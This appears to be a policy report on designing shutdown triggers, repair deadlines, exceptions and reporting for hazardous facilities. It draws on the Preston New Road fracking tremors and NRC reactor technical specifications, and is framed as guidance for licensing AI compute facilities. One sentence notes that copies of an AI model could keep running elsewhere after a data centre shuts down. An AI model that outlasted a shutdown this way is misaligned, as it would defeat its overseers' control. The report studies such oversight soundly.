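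The British Geological Survey's *Induced seismicity update at Preston New Road, Lancashire* (2019) rated the shaking "slightly damaging". Modeling for the regulator later suggested such a tremor would cause superficial damage to about 52 buildings, according to the Oil and Gas Authority's *Summary report of the scientific analysis of the data*. Before the work began, Cuadrilla's *Hydraulic Fracture Plan PNR 2* (2019) had estimated a worst case of magnitude 3.1 without mitigation and judged it very unlikely.

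The authority suspended fracking within hours of the tremor. The traffic light, which was the self-executing duty, required only a short pause before the next stage, and Cuadrilla could have resumed after 18 hours if the tremors had died down. Keeping the pumps off for longer took a shutdown order from the authority. The order had no fixed end and would last while the authority considered whether the plan's assumptions still held, according to the Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended* (2019). Cuadrilla began removing its equipment at the end of September, and in November the government announced a moratorium on fracking in England.

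#### Why the tremors continued

Verdon and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the slow spread of fluid pressure through the pores of the rock, which can take hours or days. The pressure eventually reached a previously undetected fault. The mechanism may be more complicated. *Coupled poroelastic modelling of hydraulic fracturing-induced seismicity*, by Cao, Verdon and Tao, compares this explanation with two others in which the deformation of the rock stresses the fault.

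On any of these accounts, stopping the activity did not stop the hazard at once. Cuadrilla could turn off its pumps but not quickly remove the fluid it had already injected. Of the 2,485 cubic meters it used that August, only 31 flowed back, according to the logs. Other hazards can also outlast a shutdown. For example, copies of an AI model can keep running elsewhere after one data center has stopped.

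A trigger therefore has to leave a margin for what happens after the stop. A magnitude 2.9 tremor moves the ground about 250 times as much as one of magnitude 0.5, so the red light seemed to leave a wide margin. But the small tremors were a poor guide to the large one. Kettlety and colleagues found that tremors from the growing cracks and tremors from the fault followed different statistical patterns, so a forecast based on the crack tremors could badly underestimate the fault tremors.

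It is unclear whether a longer pause after August 21 would have prevented the largest tremor. Magnitudes had already risen sharply after the sixth stage, which suggests that the injected fluid was by then affecting the fault. A longer pause would at least have delayed the seventh stage while the effects of the sixth played out. The short pause was therefore probably a bigger weakness than the threshold of 0.5, which was already very low.

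### A test for any trigger

A good trigger is a condition that the operator can measure, that occurs early enough for a shutdown to help, and that is hard to dispute.

A warning has to reach someone who can act on it. In a case before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over mine safety, nobody disputed that the warning signal on a methane monitor at a Consol mine was out of the headgate operator's sight. Methane could have passed 1.0 percent without the operator knowing to cut the power. Some conditions are visible only to someone who looks for them. At the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, acid corroded the reactor's lid for years before workers found the damage in 2002.

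The license should also say how to take the measurement. The mine regulation requires methane tests at least 12 inches from the roof, walls and floor, which prevents disputes about where the reading came from. A tremor limit such as "magnitude 0.5" is similarly unclear unless the plan names the scale and the instruments. The Preston New Road tremor that measured 1.6 on the local scale comes out at 1.9 on the moment magnitude scale. Instruments in the well also gave different magnitudes from those at the surface, and the Oil and Gas Authority reports that researchers could not find one conversion that worked for both wells.

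To judge whether a trigger comes early enough, the drafter can work backward from the harm to be avoided. The drafter has to allow for the time the operator needs to notice the condition, the time it takes to stop, and any growth in the hazard afterward. In fracking, for example, the hazard can keep growing after the activity stops. If nobody can put a limit on that growth, a trigger based on the loss of a safeguard is safer than one based on a dangerous measurement, because it can stop the activity before the hazard starts to build.

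Choosing a trigger that leaves little room for argument is harder, because precise triggers tend to miss things. For example, the Oil and Gas Authority uses magnitude because a computer can calculate it very quickly and each tremor has only one value, but magnitude may not fully reflect how hard the ground shakes under a particular house.

The NRC faced the same trade-off between precision and coverage with Criterion 4. The phrase "significant to public health and safety" can cover almost anything, and in 1993 the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety asked for more detailed guidance on what it meant. One commenter on the 1995 rule wanted to limit the risk-assessment part of the criterion to equipment that mattered in accident sequences the operators had already identified and reported. That would have been much clearer, but operators were still improving their risk assessments, which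 had revealed weaknesses at particular plants that the standard accident analyses had not fully captured. The NRC kept the broad wording, according to the Federal Register.

The vague phrase is workable because the NRC and the operator apply it when they decide what belongs in the license. They can argue for months about whether standby liquid control is significant while the old limits stay in force. Once the system is in the license, the operator checks it against stated requirements and no longer has to judge its significance. If the license required the operator to shut down whenever it faced "a significant risk", the argument over what counts as significant would begin on the day of the emergency, and the operator would make the first decision.

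## Setting the time limits and the safe state

Once a trigger has occurred, the operator needs to know how long the facility may keep running and what state it must end up in. At a US reactor, the completion time sets how long it may keep running, and this limit is a deliberate compromise. Engineers design a reactor's safety systems to work even if any one component fails, which is called the single-failure criterion. Two emergency generators satisfy it, but once one has broken, a second failure would leave the plant with no emergency power. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to every reactor operator, calls the time allowed for repair "a temporary relaxation" of the criterion.

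An NRC task group acknowledged that the length of that relaxation came mostly from engineering judgment. More serious losses generally got shorter limits. The model specifications in the 1980 letter allowed 72 hours when one of two emergency generators was out of service, but only 24 hours when both of the plant's grid connections were out.

### When the clock starts

The license for Diablo Canyon, a Californian plant with two reactors, has a part that governs how all its other limits work. This part, the NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, requires the operator to act "upon discovery" of a failure to meet a limiting condition. If a generator passes its test on March 1 and fails the next one on March 31, the completion time starts on March 31, even though the generator may have been broken for almost the whole month.

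Starting the time limit when the operator discovers a failure, rather than when the failure happens, avoids two problems, as long as the surveillance requirements make the operator test often enough. A limit that ran from the failure itself could put the operator in breach before it knew anything was wrong, and often nobody could say when the limit had started.

The clock also runs when the operator switches equipment off on purpose, for example to service it. According to the version of the NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability* that gives the explanatory notes, or bases, for the U.S. EPR reactor design, operators should not use completion times merely for convenience. They should also look for an alternative if the work would put backup equipment out of action.

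Operators have relied heavily on these allowances. Samanta, Kim and colleagues' *Handbook of Methods for Risk-Based Analysis of Technical Specifications* describes how plants increasingly scheduled routine maintenance during operation, using times originally meant for repairs. Each job could meet its own deadline even though the equipment was out of service for much of the year. A completion time limits only a single outage, so a drafter who wants to limit the yearly total has to write a separate limit.

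### The reactor modes

Diablo Canyon's reactors are pressurized-water reactors. Pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling, and the hot water then heats a separate supply of water in the steam generators. That second supply boils and drives the turbine. Because the fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, the specifications divide the plant's condition into six modes. These are the definitions for Westinghouse reactors in the 1980 model specifications:

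| Mode | Name | Chain reaction | Average coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Running, at 5% of full power or more | 350°F or above |
| 2 | Startup | Running or close to it, below 5% of full power | 350°F or above |
| 3 | Hot standby | Stopped | 350°F or above |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Stopped | Between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Stopped | 200°F or below |
| 6 | Refueling | Stopped, with the reactor's lid unbolted or removed | 140°F or below |

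The operator reaches the safe state by bringing the plant down to a mode where the limiting condition no longer applies. At Diablo Canyon, an operator with broken equipment also may not start the plant up into a mode that requires that equipment unless the specifications allow the plant to run in that mode indefinitely without it, the operator has assessed the risk and found it acceptable, or the specific limit allows the move. Without some such rule, an operator could shut down to meet a deadline and then restart with the same fault and a new completion time.

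### The general shutdown rule

Many limits have their own instructions for what to do when the repair time runs out. Behind them is a general rule, LCO 3.0.3 (LCO stands for limiting condition for operation). It applies when the operator has not completed the required actions, when the specifications have no instructions for the situation, or when they refer the operator to it directly. At Diablo Canyon the operator must then:

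- begin the shutdown within 1 hour;
- reach Mode 3 within 7 hours;
- reach Mode 4 within 13 hours;
- reach Mode 5 within 37 hours.

All four time limits run from the same moment. The operator can stop at an earlier step if the limiting condition no longer applies there, or return to power if it completes the repair during the shutdown.

The bases for the U.S. EPR, which use the same 37-hour limit, explain why the operator gets this long. In the first hour, the crew prepares and coordinates with the grid's dispatcher, who has to keep the grid stable as the plant's output falls. The later deadlines let the crew cool the plant slowly, because rapid cooling stresses hot metal parts. They are also long enough to meet with only the minimum required equipment working, which is sensible because the operator is shutting down after something has broken. A rushed shutdown could cause an upset that requires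 the broken equipment.

The intermediate deadlines keep an operator from staying at full power for many hours and then cooling the plant in a hurry, which a 37-hour limit alone would allow. The 7-hour limit makes the operator stop the chain reaction early, which removes most of the heat, and leaves the slower cooling for later. The NRC's 1980 model also allowed 37 hours in total but was stricter about the first step. It required hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown within the next 6 and cold shutdown within the following 30. The Diablo Canyon version gives six more hours to the first step and six fewer to the last.

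An operator that finishes one shutdown step early can use the time saved for the next. In the example in the NRC bases, a plant that reaches Mode 3 in 2 hours has 11 more hours to reach Mode 4, because the limit for Mode 4 is still 13 hours from the start. If each step had its own allowance, finishing one early would bring the next deadline forward, and the crew would have a reason to go slowly.

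For some hazards, shutting down the reactor is the wrong response. One example is the minimum water level in the used-fuel pool, which applies while workers are moving fuel there. If the water is too low, the operator must stop moving the fuel. The general shutdown rule does not apply, because shutting down the reactor would not protect the fuel in the pool.

### One generator fails, then the other

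Suppose a test at 8 a.m. on Monday shows that one of a reactor's two emergency generators will not start. Under the 1980 model, the operator has 72 hours to repair it (Lochbaum's illustration used seven days). If the generator is still broken at 8 a.m. on Thursday, the operator has to shut down the reactor. Specifications can set their own shutdown steps, but in this example the plant follows the general rule.

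Now suppose the second generator fails at noon on Tuesday. The 1980 letter explains that, with few exceptions, the instructions for each system covered only a single failure, because there were too many combinations of failures to list. The general rule covers the rest. If the plant's license sets no repair time for the loss of both generators, the operator must start shutting down within an hour.

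| Step | Only the first generator fails | The second also fails at noon on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Repair time ends | Thursday, 8 a.m. | No repair time |
| Begin shutdown by | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 1 p.m. |
| Mode 3 by | Thursday, 3 p.m. | Tuesday, 7 p.m. |
| Mode 4 by | Thursday, 9 p.m. | Wednesday, 1 a.m. |
| Mode 5 by | Friday, 9 p.m. | Thursday, 1 a.m. |

If both generators are broken, the reactor must be cold seven hours before the first repair time would have ended. A license can also allow a short period to restore one of the two, like the 12 hours in Lochbaum's example, which would delay the shutdown steps.

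If the crew repairs the second generator at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, it can call off the shutdown. But the 72 hours for the first generator began Monday morning and do not restart, so the Thursday deadline still applies.

A broken generator combined with a failed pump can also force a shutdown. The NRC counts a pump as "operable" only if its power supply, cooling and controls also work. Under a strict reading, a broken generator would make every pump it supplies inoperable, each with its own deadline. The 1980 letter let operators follow the generator's deadline alone if the normal power supply was available and the duplicate equipment on the other side of the plant worked. If a cooling pump on that side was out of service for another reason, the operator had to shut down, because losing the grid could leave one pump without power and the other not working. Diablo Canyon's license instead requires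 the operator to check whether the combined failures have removed a safety function and, if they have, to follow the instructions for that loss.

### When shutting down is the greater risk

These deadlines assume that a reactor is safer shut down than running with broken equipment. That is usually a fair assumption, but it can fail when the shutdown itself requires the broken equipment. A running reactor sends its heat to the turbine, but after a shutdown the plant depends on other systems to remove the decay heat, and those may be the broken ones. Shutting down can also cause new faults. *Risk-Based Evaluation of Allowed Outage Times (AOTs) Considering Risk of Shutdown*, by Mankamo, Kim and Samanta, lists among the main dangers a loss of grid power caused by the shutdown, which is what emergency generators are there to cover.

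The method for comparing the two risks came from work on a Finnish reactor. In *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993) applied it to Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi. They estimated, for each event that could threaten cooling, such as a loss of grid power, the chance that cooling would then fail and the core would be damaged.

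For a plant that keeps running, they multiplied that chance by how often the event occurs, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the average repair time. For a plant that shuts down, they multiplied the same kind of chance by the probability that the event would occur during the shutdown or the repair, then added up the results.

If the plant keeps running, the risk builds up steadily until the repair is done, whereas if it shuts down, the risk jumps at the start and then usually builds more slowly, because the decay heat falls and the crew has longer to recover from a second failure. It is therefore safer to keep running for a short repair and to shut down for a long one. Mankamo and colleagues treat the break-even repair time, at which the two total risks are equal, as a guide to the right completion time.

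They looked in particular at Grand Gulf's standby service water system, which carries heat away from the plant's cooling equipment and also cools the emergency generators. It has three trains, or separate sets of pumps and pipes.

| Trains failed | Core-damage frequency while running, compared with normal | Repair time beyond which shutting down is safer |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 7 times | About 3 days |
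| Two | About 160 times | About 3 days |
| Three | About 3,600 times | About 14 days |

With two trains out, shutting down was about twice as likely to lead to core damage as continuing to run for the average repair time. With three out, it was about three times as likely. The plant's specifications nevertheless required an immediate shutdown when two trains failed. The operator must choose between running and shutting down with the same two trains broken. The 160-fold increase in risk is relative to normal operation, which is no longer an option, so it does not show that shutting down is safer.

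Mankamo and colleagues recommended giving the crew one day to assess the damage. If the crew expected to repair one train by the end of the second day, the plant could keep running until then. Otherwise, it should begin shutting down at once. They also proposed cutting the time to reach cold shutdown from 36 hours to 12, because a plant that is going to shut down should not stay long in the transition. The worst course was to run until the deadline and then shut down anyway, because this combined the risk of continued operation with the risk of shutting down. In their other paper, they estimated that under a two-day limit the crew would repair at least one train in time in about 95 percent of cases, and in 4.5 percent it would have to shut down with both trains still broken.

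A deadline also changes how crews work. An earlier study of emergency generators in Finland and Sweden, which Mankamo and colleagues cite, found that crews worked faster under a 3-day limit than under a 30-day one. Some of that speed comes from cutting paperwork and postponing less urgent jobs, but a very short limit could lead to hasty, poor repairs.

The factor of two at Grand Gulf is a rough estimate. It comes from one plant and relies mostly on generic failure data. The calculation left out fires and floods, which may add more risk to a running reactor than to one that is shut down. It also left out some mistakes that are more likely during a shutdown, such as opening the wrong valve and draining water from where it is needed. These omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger. The study does show fairly convincingly that the risk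 of shutting down is too large to ignore for systems that remove decay heat. It suggests the same may be true of emergency power systems, but it did not calculate the risk for them.

Setting deadlines purely by such calculations could also create a bad incentive. If the license allowed more time for two failures than for one, an operator that could not finish a repair on time might have a reason to declare a second failure. Mankamo and colleagues raise this problem and advise against relying on the numbers alone.

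### Stopping before the plant is cold

If part of the danger lies in shutting down, one remedy is to require a less complete shutdown. The Technical Specifications Task Force, which represents groups of reactor owners, has proposed this for many limits. Its *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) contains standard proposals that individual plants can adopt. One of them, TSTF-423, lets boiling-water reactors stop at hot shutdown (Mode 3 for these reactors) instead of cold shutdown (Mode 4). Another, TSTF-422, lets pressurized-water reactors built by Combustion Engineering stop at hot shutdown, which is Mode 4 for them.

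The case for TSTF-422 is that cooling a pressurized-water reactor all the way down means losing the use of its steam generators to remove heat. In cold shutdown the plant relies on a separate shutdown cooling system, and past events show that starting and running that system carries a non-negligible risk of core damage. The proposal covers 26 specifications, including the one for AC power, so a plant that adopted it could go to hot shutdown and stay there if a backup generator was not repaired. The supporting analysis, which the NRC approved in 2001, found the risk in the new end states equal to or lower than in the old ones.

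The industry also has a commercial reason to want this change, and the proposal form lists the benefit as "Shortens Outages". That does not make the safety argument wrong, but the argument does not fit every failure. In the Grand Gulf study, Mankamo and colleagues recommended going to cold shutdown quickly because the plant had another way of removing decay heat in that state. The safest state therefore depends on which equipment is broken and what the plant can use in its place. TSTF-422 partly allows for this by keeping cold shutdown as the requirement for two of the specifications when the safety function is lost completely.

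The change also opened a loophole in the startup rule, whose first exception lets an operator enter any mode where the plant may remain indefinitely. Once the specifications let a plant stay in hot shutdown indefinitely with broken equipment, an operator could have heated a cold plant up to hot shutdown without repairing the equipment or assessing the risk. In July 2009 the NRC asked the task force to close the loophole, and the revised proposals add a note to each affected action to prevent this. A drafter who relaxes the safe state should check every other rule that refers to it.

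### Calculated completion times

The same kind of risk calculation can replace the fixed repair time. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, set out a method in *Risk-Informed Technical Specification Initiative 4B, Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006). The task force turned the method into a standard proposal, TSTF-505, which lets an operator calculate a "risk-informed completion time" from its own plant's risk assessment.

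The arithmetic is short. In EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, the added probability of core damage equals the added core-damage frequency multiplied by how long the fault lasts. If the license sets a maximum for that probability, a risk budget, the formula can be turned around:

allowed time = risk budget ÷ added core-damage frequency

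Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is 1 in 100,000 and a broken generator adds 3 in 10,000 a year to the core-damage frequency. The time limit is the first number divided by the second, which is one-thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days. The same formula would give 36 days for a minor fault that added only 1 in 10,000 a year, but the NRC training manual caps the limit at 30 days.

Another failure can shorten the time limit. Suppose that one on the fourth day raises the added frequency tenfold, to 3 in 1,000 a year. The plant has by then used about a third of its budget, and at the new rate the rest will last about 20 hours. Under the NRC manual, the operator must recalculate within 12 hours of an unplanned change, or within the ordinary completion time if that is shorter. More than half of the remaining time could therefore pass before the operator knew the new deadline.

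One objection to the method is that it lets operators run longer with broken equipment. That is its purpose, and the NRC's model evaluation of TSTF-505 describes it as a way to "evaluate and extend" completion times. The fixed time stays in the specifications, but the operator can use a longer one if the calculation supports it. In the example, 72 hours becomes 12 days, about four times as long.

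In the manual, the NRC answers that risk-based changes to the specifications should maintain or improve safety while removing unnecessary burdens. The agency also relies on the cap, the duty to recalculate, and a ban on using a calculated time when an operator chooses to take every train of a required system out of service. In 2013 the manual still allowed a calculated time after an unplanned loss of every train, if the operator's risk model treated at least one train as partly functional. The NRC was pressing the industry about such cases in December 2016.

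NRC staff had also questioned a draft of the guideline. They read it as allowing an operator to use 10 percent of the calculated time before taking extra precautions. With a 30-day limit, they pointed out, that could mean three days without them. The rules have continued to change, and the NRC approved a revision of the program in December 2023, according to the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024).

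The NRC's answer is strongest when several systems have faults at once. Fixed time limits are mostly set for one system at a time, and Samanta and colleagues note that the specifications do not explicitly address many combinations of failures across different systems. A calculation that covers the whole plant can show that two faults that are tolerable separately are dangerous together, and so shorten the deadline.

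A limit calculated from a risk model is weaker when the model is wrong. If the broken generator really adds ten times as much risk as the model predicts, a plant that runs for the full 12 days takes on a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, ten times its risk budget. Under the fixed 72-hour limit, the same error would mean a chance of about 1 in 40,000. A fixed limit restrains the operator even when the model is badly wrong, so it is safer for any facility that lacks a well-tested risk model, as an AI compute facility would.

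## Allowing exceptions

A fixed deadline will sometimes force a shutdown that makes nobody safer. US reactor operators have four main ways to run past a limit in the technical specifications. Three are lawful, but under the fourth, enforcement discretion, the operator breaks its license and the NRC agrees in advance not to punish it. All four matter only once someone decides that equipment has failed, and the operator makes that decision first.

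### Who decides that equipment has failed

A limiting condition requires equipment to be "operable", which broadly means able to do the safety job the license relies on it for. When a crew finds a leaking valve or a vibrating pump, the operator judges whether the equipment can still do that job. This judgment is called an operability determination, and NRC inspectors review it afterward, according to the agency's *Operability Guidance*. If the operator judges the pump operable, no completion time starts, the reactor keeps running and the operator doesn't need to ask for an exception.

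Under a self-executing shutdown duty, therefore, the operator first judges whether it must shut down, even though it loses money if it does. Even an honest operator can give itself the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

A number in the license leaves less room for doubt. At Millstone 3, a reactor in Connecticut, one of the emergency pumps that supply water to the steam generators has to reach a set pressure within 90 seconds, because the accident analysis shows that the steam generators can remove the reactor's heat for that long without fresh water. In 2023 the pump started but took 187 seconds, too long to count as operable, according to Dominion Energy's *Request for Enforcement Discretion from the Shutdown Requirement of Technical Specification 3.7.1.2* (2026). The license usually sets no such number for a hairline crack in a pipe support, so the operator's judgment matters much more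 there.

### Four ways past a limit

| Route | Who decides | Test | How long | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period for a missed test | The operator | The operator overlooked a required test and has no sign that the equipment has failed | 24 hours in the 1987 version; now up to the normal interval between tests, if longer | The plant's own records of problems and repairs |
| Emergency departure | A licensed senior operator, at minimum | The public needs protection immediately, and no adequate action within the license is apparent | No fixed number of hours | A report to the NRC within an hour, then a written one |
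| Emergency license amendment | The NRC | Delay would force a shutdown or a cut in power, and the change raises no significant new hazard | As long as the amendment provides, which may be permanently | A public notice after the NRC issues it |
| Enforcement discretion | An NRC regional administrator, with headquarters' agreement | The operator could not reasonably have avoided the problem, and running on adds at most minimal risk | Usually days | A written request and a published letter |

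The grace period comes from Generic Letter 87-09, which the NRC sent operators in 1987. Until then, an operator that forgot a test generally had to treat the equipment as broken, and a short completion time could force a shutdown over a scheduling mistake. The NRC reasoned that most tests show the equipment works, so a missed test is weak evidence of a fault. It offered operators up to 24 hours to do the test before a completion time shorter than that forced them to act. Standard specifications now allow a longer delay if the normal test interval exceeds 24 hours, but the operator must assess the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. If the equipment then fails the test, the completion time starts at once.

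Under 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), a crew may depart from its license in an emergency when it has no time to call the NRC. A crew might, for example, use a pump in a way the license forbids because that is the only way to get water to the core. The test concerns danger to the public, so an operator can't use the exception just to avoid an expensive shutdown. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve such a departure. The agency proposed the exception in the early 1980s, in *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency*. The newer Part 53, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, has nearly the same test.

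An emergency amendment changes the limit itself. The NRC can issue one without first inviting public comment or offering a hearing, but it won't skip these steps for an operator that abused the emergency process by applying late. Dominion, which runs Millstone, estimates that processing takes about five days. Many completion times are only 72 hours, and enforcement discretion exists largely for cases where an amendment would come too late.

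### How enforcement discretion works

The procedure is now in the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Appendix F Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), which replaced Inspection Manual Chapter 0410. The operator has to show that it understands the fault, that there is no time to amend the license, and that it has a plan to limit the added risk. As a guide, the extra probability of core damage over the whole period of discretion should not exceed 5 in 10 million. A broken generator that adds 3 in 10,000 a year to the core-damage frequency would reach that figure in about 15 hours. The NRC does not treat the figure as pass-fail and also accepts a qualitative argument.

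The NRC will not grant discretion for planned maintenance, for running beyond a safety limit or for a violation that has already happened. A request does not extend the completion time, so if that time ends before the agency decides, the operator must start to shut down.

The manual is less clear about how long exceptions may last. One passage requires a special justification for exceptions longer than five days, another for those longer than 72 hours, and the manual describes its time frames as guidelines, not absolute limits. It is stricter about records, requiring the operator to follow its oral request with a written one within two working days. The NRC then has two working days to answer in a letter, and it posts the letter online whether or not it granted the request.

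The relief covers only the overrun. The NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion* explains that a violation still occurs and that the agency normally takes action over any earlier violations that caused it. The NRC (2026) revised its wider enforcement policy in February, but none of the changes it listed affects this procedure.

### A grant at Millstone

At 11:18 a.m. on January 23, 2022, an exhaust fan at Millstone 3 tripped its circuit breaker and set off fire alarms. The fan served an area with two kinds of pumps, one of which circulates cooling water to plant equipment. A standby fan started automatically. Maintenance workers found that the broken fan's motor shaft had bent, according to Dominion's request, which the NRC released.

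The license gave Dominion 72 hours to fix the fan. At 8:30 a.m. on January 26, with less than three hours left, the company asked by telephone for another 72. It had already warned the NRC's resident inspector that it might ask. The NRC granted the request during the call, so Millstone 3 could run until 11:18 a.m. on January 29 without the repair. The NRC's public list of grants shows January 31 as the confirmation date, two days after the extra time ran out.

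Dominion's 2026 document about the slow pump shows in more detail what an operator has to argue. Dominion emailed the draft to the NRC on January 1, and it is unclear whether the company ever filed it. The company wanted 48 hours beyond a 72-hour limit. Workers had replaced the pump's governor, which controls the speed of its turbine, and were adjusting the linkage between the governor and a valve. Each adjustment could take 14 hours, and five might be needed. In the meantime, Dominion would protect the two other emergency feedwater pumps, postpone work in the plant's electrical switchyard and brief each shift on what to do if all AC power failed.

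Under Dominion's timetable, the pump would be operable at 12:30 p.m. on January 4, five minutes before the extra time ended. That is a thin margin when the NRC asks for a "high likelihood" of finishing in time, even though the timetable allowed for all five adjustments.

### The case for exceptions

Shutting down carries risks, as the Grand Gulf calculations showed. The NRC's manual describes full operation and cold shutdown as the two safest conditions for a reactor, and the change between them as a possible source of added risk. If a crew needs six more hours to finish a repair, a forced shutdown may expose the plant to that risk for very little benefit.

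The public may also need the power during a severe storm or heat wave, when losing a large reactor could help bring down a strained grid and harm hospitals and people who depend on heating or cooling. The NRC has a separate procedure for this. A government body or an independent one, such as a regional power authority, must first determine that there is an emergency, and the operator must give the NRC the name and telephone number of the official who did so. The NRC then weighs the harm from losing the power against the radiological risk. The procedure sensibly does not let the operator declare the emergency, since the operator profits from staying online.

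### The case against

The main objection is that if regulators routinely grant extra time, operators will come to expect it and have less reason to keep spare parts or replace aging equipment early. The NRC evidently worries about this, because it warns operators in its manual not to plan on requesting discretion once something breaks and not to wait until discretion is the only option left.

The slow pump at Millstone gives the objection some support. NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Dominion Nuclear Connecticut, Inc* (2014) concerned the same pump and the same 72-hour limit. That August the agency issued a preliminary finding of low-to-moderate safety significance involving the pump, according to The Day's *NRC issues 'white' finding on Millstone* (2014). The pump failed its test in 2023 and again at the end of 2025. In the draft, Dominion Energy argued that it could not reasonably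 have foreseen the latest failure, and its answer about previous instances mentioned 2023 but not 2014. The failures may have had different causes, and the pump passed several quarterly tests after 2023. Still, an official with only a few hours to decide would want the whole history.

The NRC's analysts also work under time pressure. They make their own risk assessment, but they depend on the operator for much of what they know about the fault and the repair. Officials in that position can be too generous, and the extra weeks the NRC gave Davis-Besse before workers found its corroded lid illustrate this risk.

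### What the count shows

NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists the notices by year. The totals below leave out two denials, one extension and 54 notices from 2002 that went to individual operators at the Dresden plant.

| Years | Grants | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 61 | About 15 |
| 2004–2010 | 19 | About 3 |
| 2011–2014 | 25 | About 6 |
| 2015–2019 | 8 | Fewer than 2 |
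| 2020–2025 | 16 | About 3 |

The NRC granted discretion five times in 2024 and twice in 2025, the second time to the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina on November 19. The agency last updated its list on December 9, 2025, so the list does not cover 2026. In May 2026, NRC's *Information Collection* (2026) estimated that four operators a year would ask for discretion, each spending about 150 hours on the request.

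Judging by these numbers, relief does not appear to have become routine across the industry. With more than 90 reactors in operation, the average reactor would go over 30 years between grants at the recent rate. Reactor closures explain little of the fall in grants since 2003, because the United States had only about ten more reactors then.

Some plants received grants repeatedly, which the average doesn't show. Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas, received eight of the 58 grants from 2007 to 2025, and the NRC also turned it down once. Fermi 2 in Michigan received two within seven weeks in 2023. If deadlines have come to seem movable, this has probably happened at particular plants, though the list doesn't show whether the same fault recurred.

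The count is also a poor measure of how often reactors run with broken equipment. It omits cases in which an operator judges a damaged pump operable, gets an amendment, or uses a calculated completion time of up to 30 days. The NRC expects plants with calculated times to need discretion only in exceptionally rare cases, so longer deadlines, rather than faster repairs, may explain some of the recent decline in grants. Longer deadlines can't explain the sharpest drop, from 20 grants in 2003 to two in 2004, because the industry did not publish its guidelines for calculated times until 2006.

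The list shows two denials in 26 years, but the NRC's true refusal rate could be much higher than that implies. Operators usually discuss a problem informally with the agency before applying, and if they drop the idea at that stage, the NRC requires no further documentation.

### Rules for the drafter

The license should name who can grant exceptions. In an emergency, that has to be a qualified person on site, because nobody else can act in time. An official outside the company, senior to the plant's day-to-day inspector, should decide any other exception. The operator will still have to make the first judgment about whether equipment works. The license can limit that discretion by setting numerical tests, like Millstone's 90 seconds, and by treating equipment as failed if the operator has not documented a conclusion within a set time.

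It should also set a single cap on the duration, stated in one place. If the cap is 72 hours, an operator that needs longer should have to apply for a change to the license. The original deadline should stay in force while the regulator considers a request, as it does under the NRC's procedure, because otherwise an operator could gain time just by asking.

Each exception should need a written reason specific to the event. The NRC departed from this in February 2026, when it gave reactor operators blanket discretion over some reports of nonemergency events, citing executive actions to reduce regulation. Such relief is more like a change to the rule than a response to an unexpected fault. The written reason should also list every earlier exception for the same equipment, so that an official with only a few hours doesn't have to search for them.

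Finally, the regulator should publish the decision before the extra time ends. For the Millstone fan, two working days for each letter meant the written record came too late for anyone outside the NRC to object. A short notice on the day of the decision would be enough, with the full reasoning to follow. The regulator should also publish refusals, withdrawn requests, and any operability determination that keeps a facility running on damaged equipment. Otherwise an operator could avoid public notice by declaring that the equipment still works.

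## Checking that the operator complies

Usually no official is present when an operator discovers a fault that starts a completion time. The NRC learns of such faults mostly from the operator, which tests its own equipment, logs the results, phones the NRC when a required shutdown begins and sends a written report afterward. NRC inspectors based at the plant can then check those accounts against the equipment.

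### Tests and logs

The surveillance requirements set how often the operator tests each piece of equipment. For an emergency generator the interval is typically 31 days, and the standard specifications let an operator extend an interval by a quarter, in this case to nearly 39 days. If the generator fails, the shift crew logs when it declared the generator inoperable. An inspector can later count from that entry to check whether the operator met its deadline.

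The NRC's training manual distinguishes "performing" a surveillance from "meeting" it. A crew performs the surveillance by running the test, but the operator meets it only while the generator would pass. If a worker finds the generator leaking oil ten days after a successful test, the operator can't wait for the next test to decide whether the generator still works.

The same manual describes a change that lets operators move test intervals out of the license and into a program they run themselves. Testing less often can reduce wear on equipment, but it also means failures go unnoticed for longer. A generator that breaks at a random time stays broken for about two weeks on average before a monthly test reveals the failure, and for about six weeks if the test is quarterly. The intervals should probably stay in the license for a new kind of facility, because there is no record of how often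 its equipment fails.

### The telephone call and the written report

An operator must telephone the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown that its technical specifications require, under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72). During the event, the operator must also report immediately if the plant's condition worsens, pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and keep a line open to the NRC if asked.

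Under the eCFR's *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73), the operator must then submit a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. A report is required after the operator completes a required shutdown or after any operation that the specifications prohibited, such as running past a completion time. According to the NRC's training material, the reporting rules are meant to help the emergency response and to apply past experience to how plants operate.

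The earlier example of a generator with a 72-hour repair time shows how the two rules fit together.

| Time | At the plant | What the operator owes the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The generator fails its test | Nothing yet |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | The repair time ends with the generator still broken | Nothing yet |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The crew starts to reduce power | A telephone call by 1 p.m. |
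| Thursday, 3 p.m. | The reactor reaches Mode 3, with the chain reaction stopped | A written report within 60 days |

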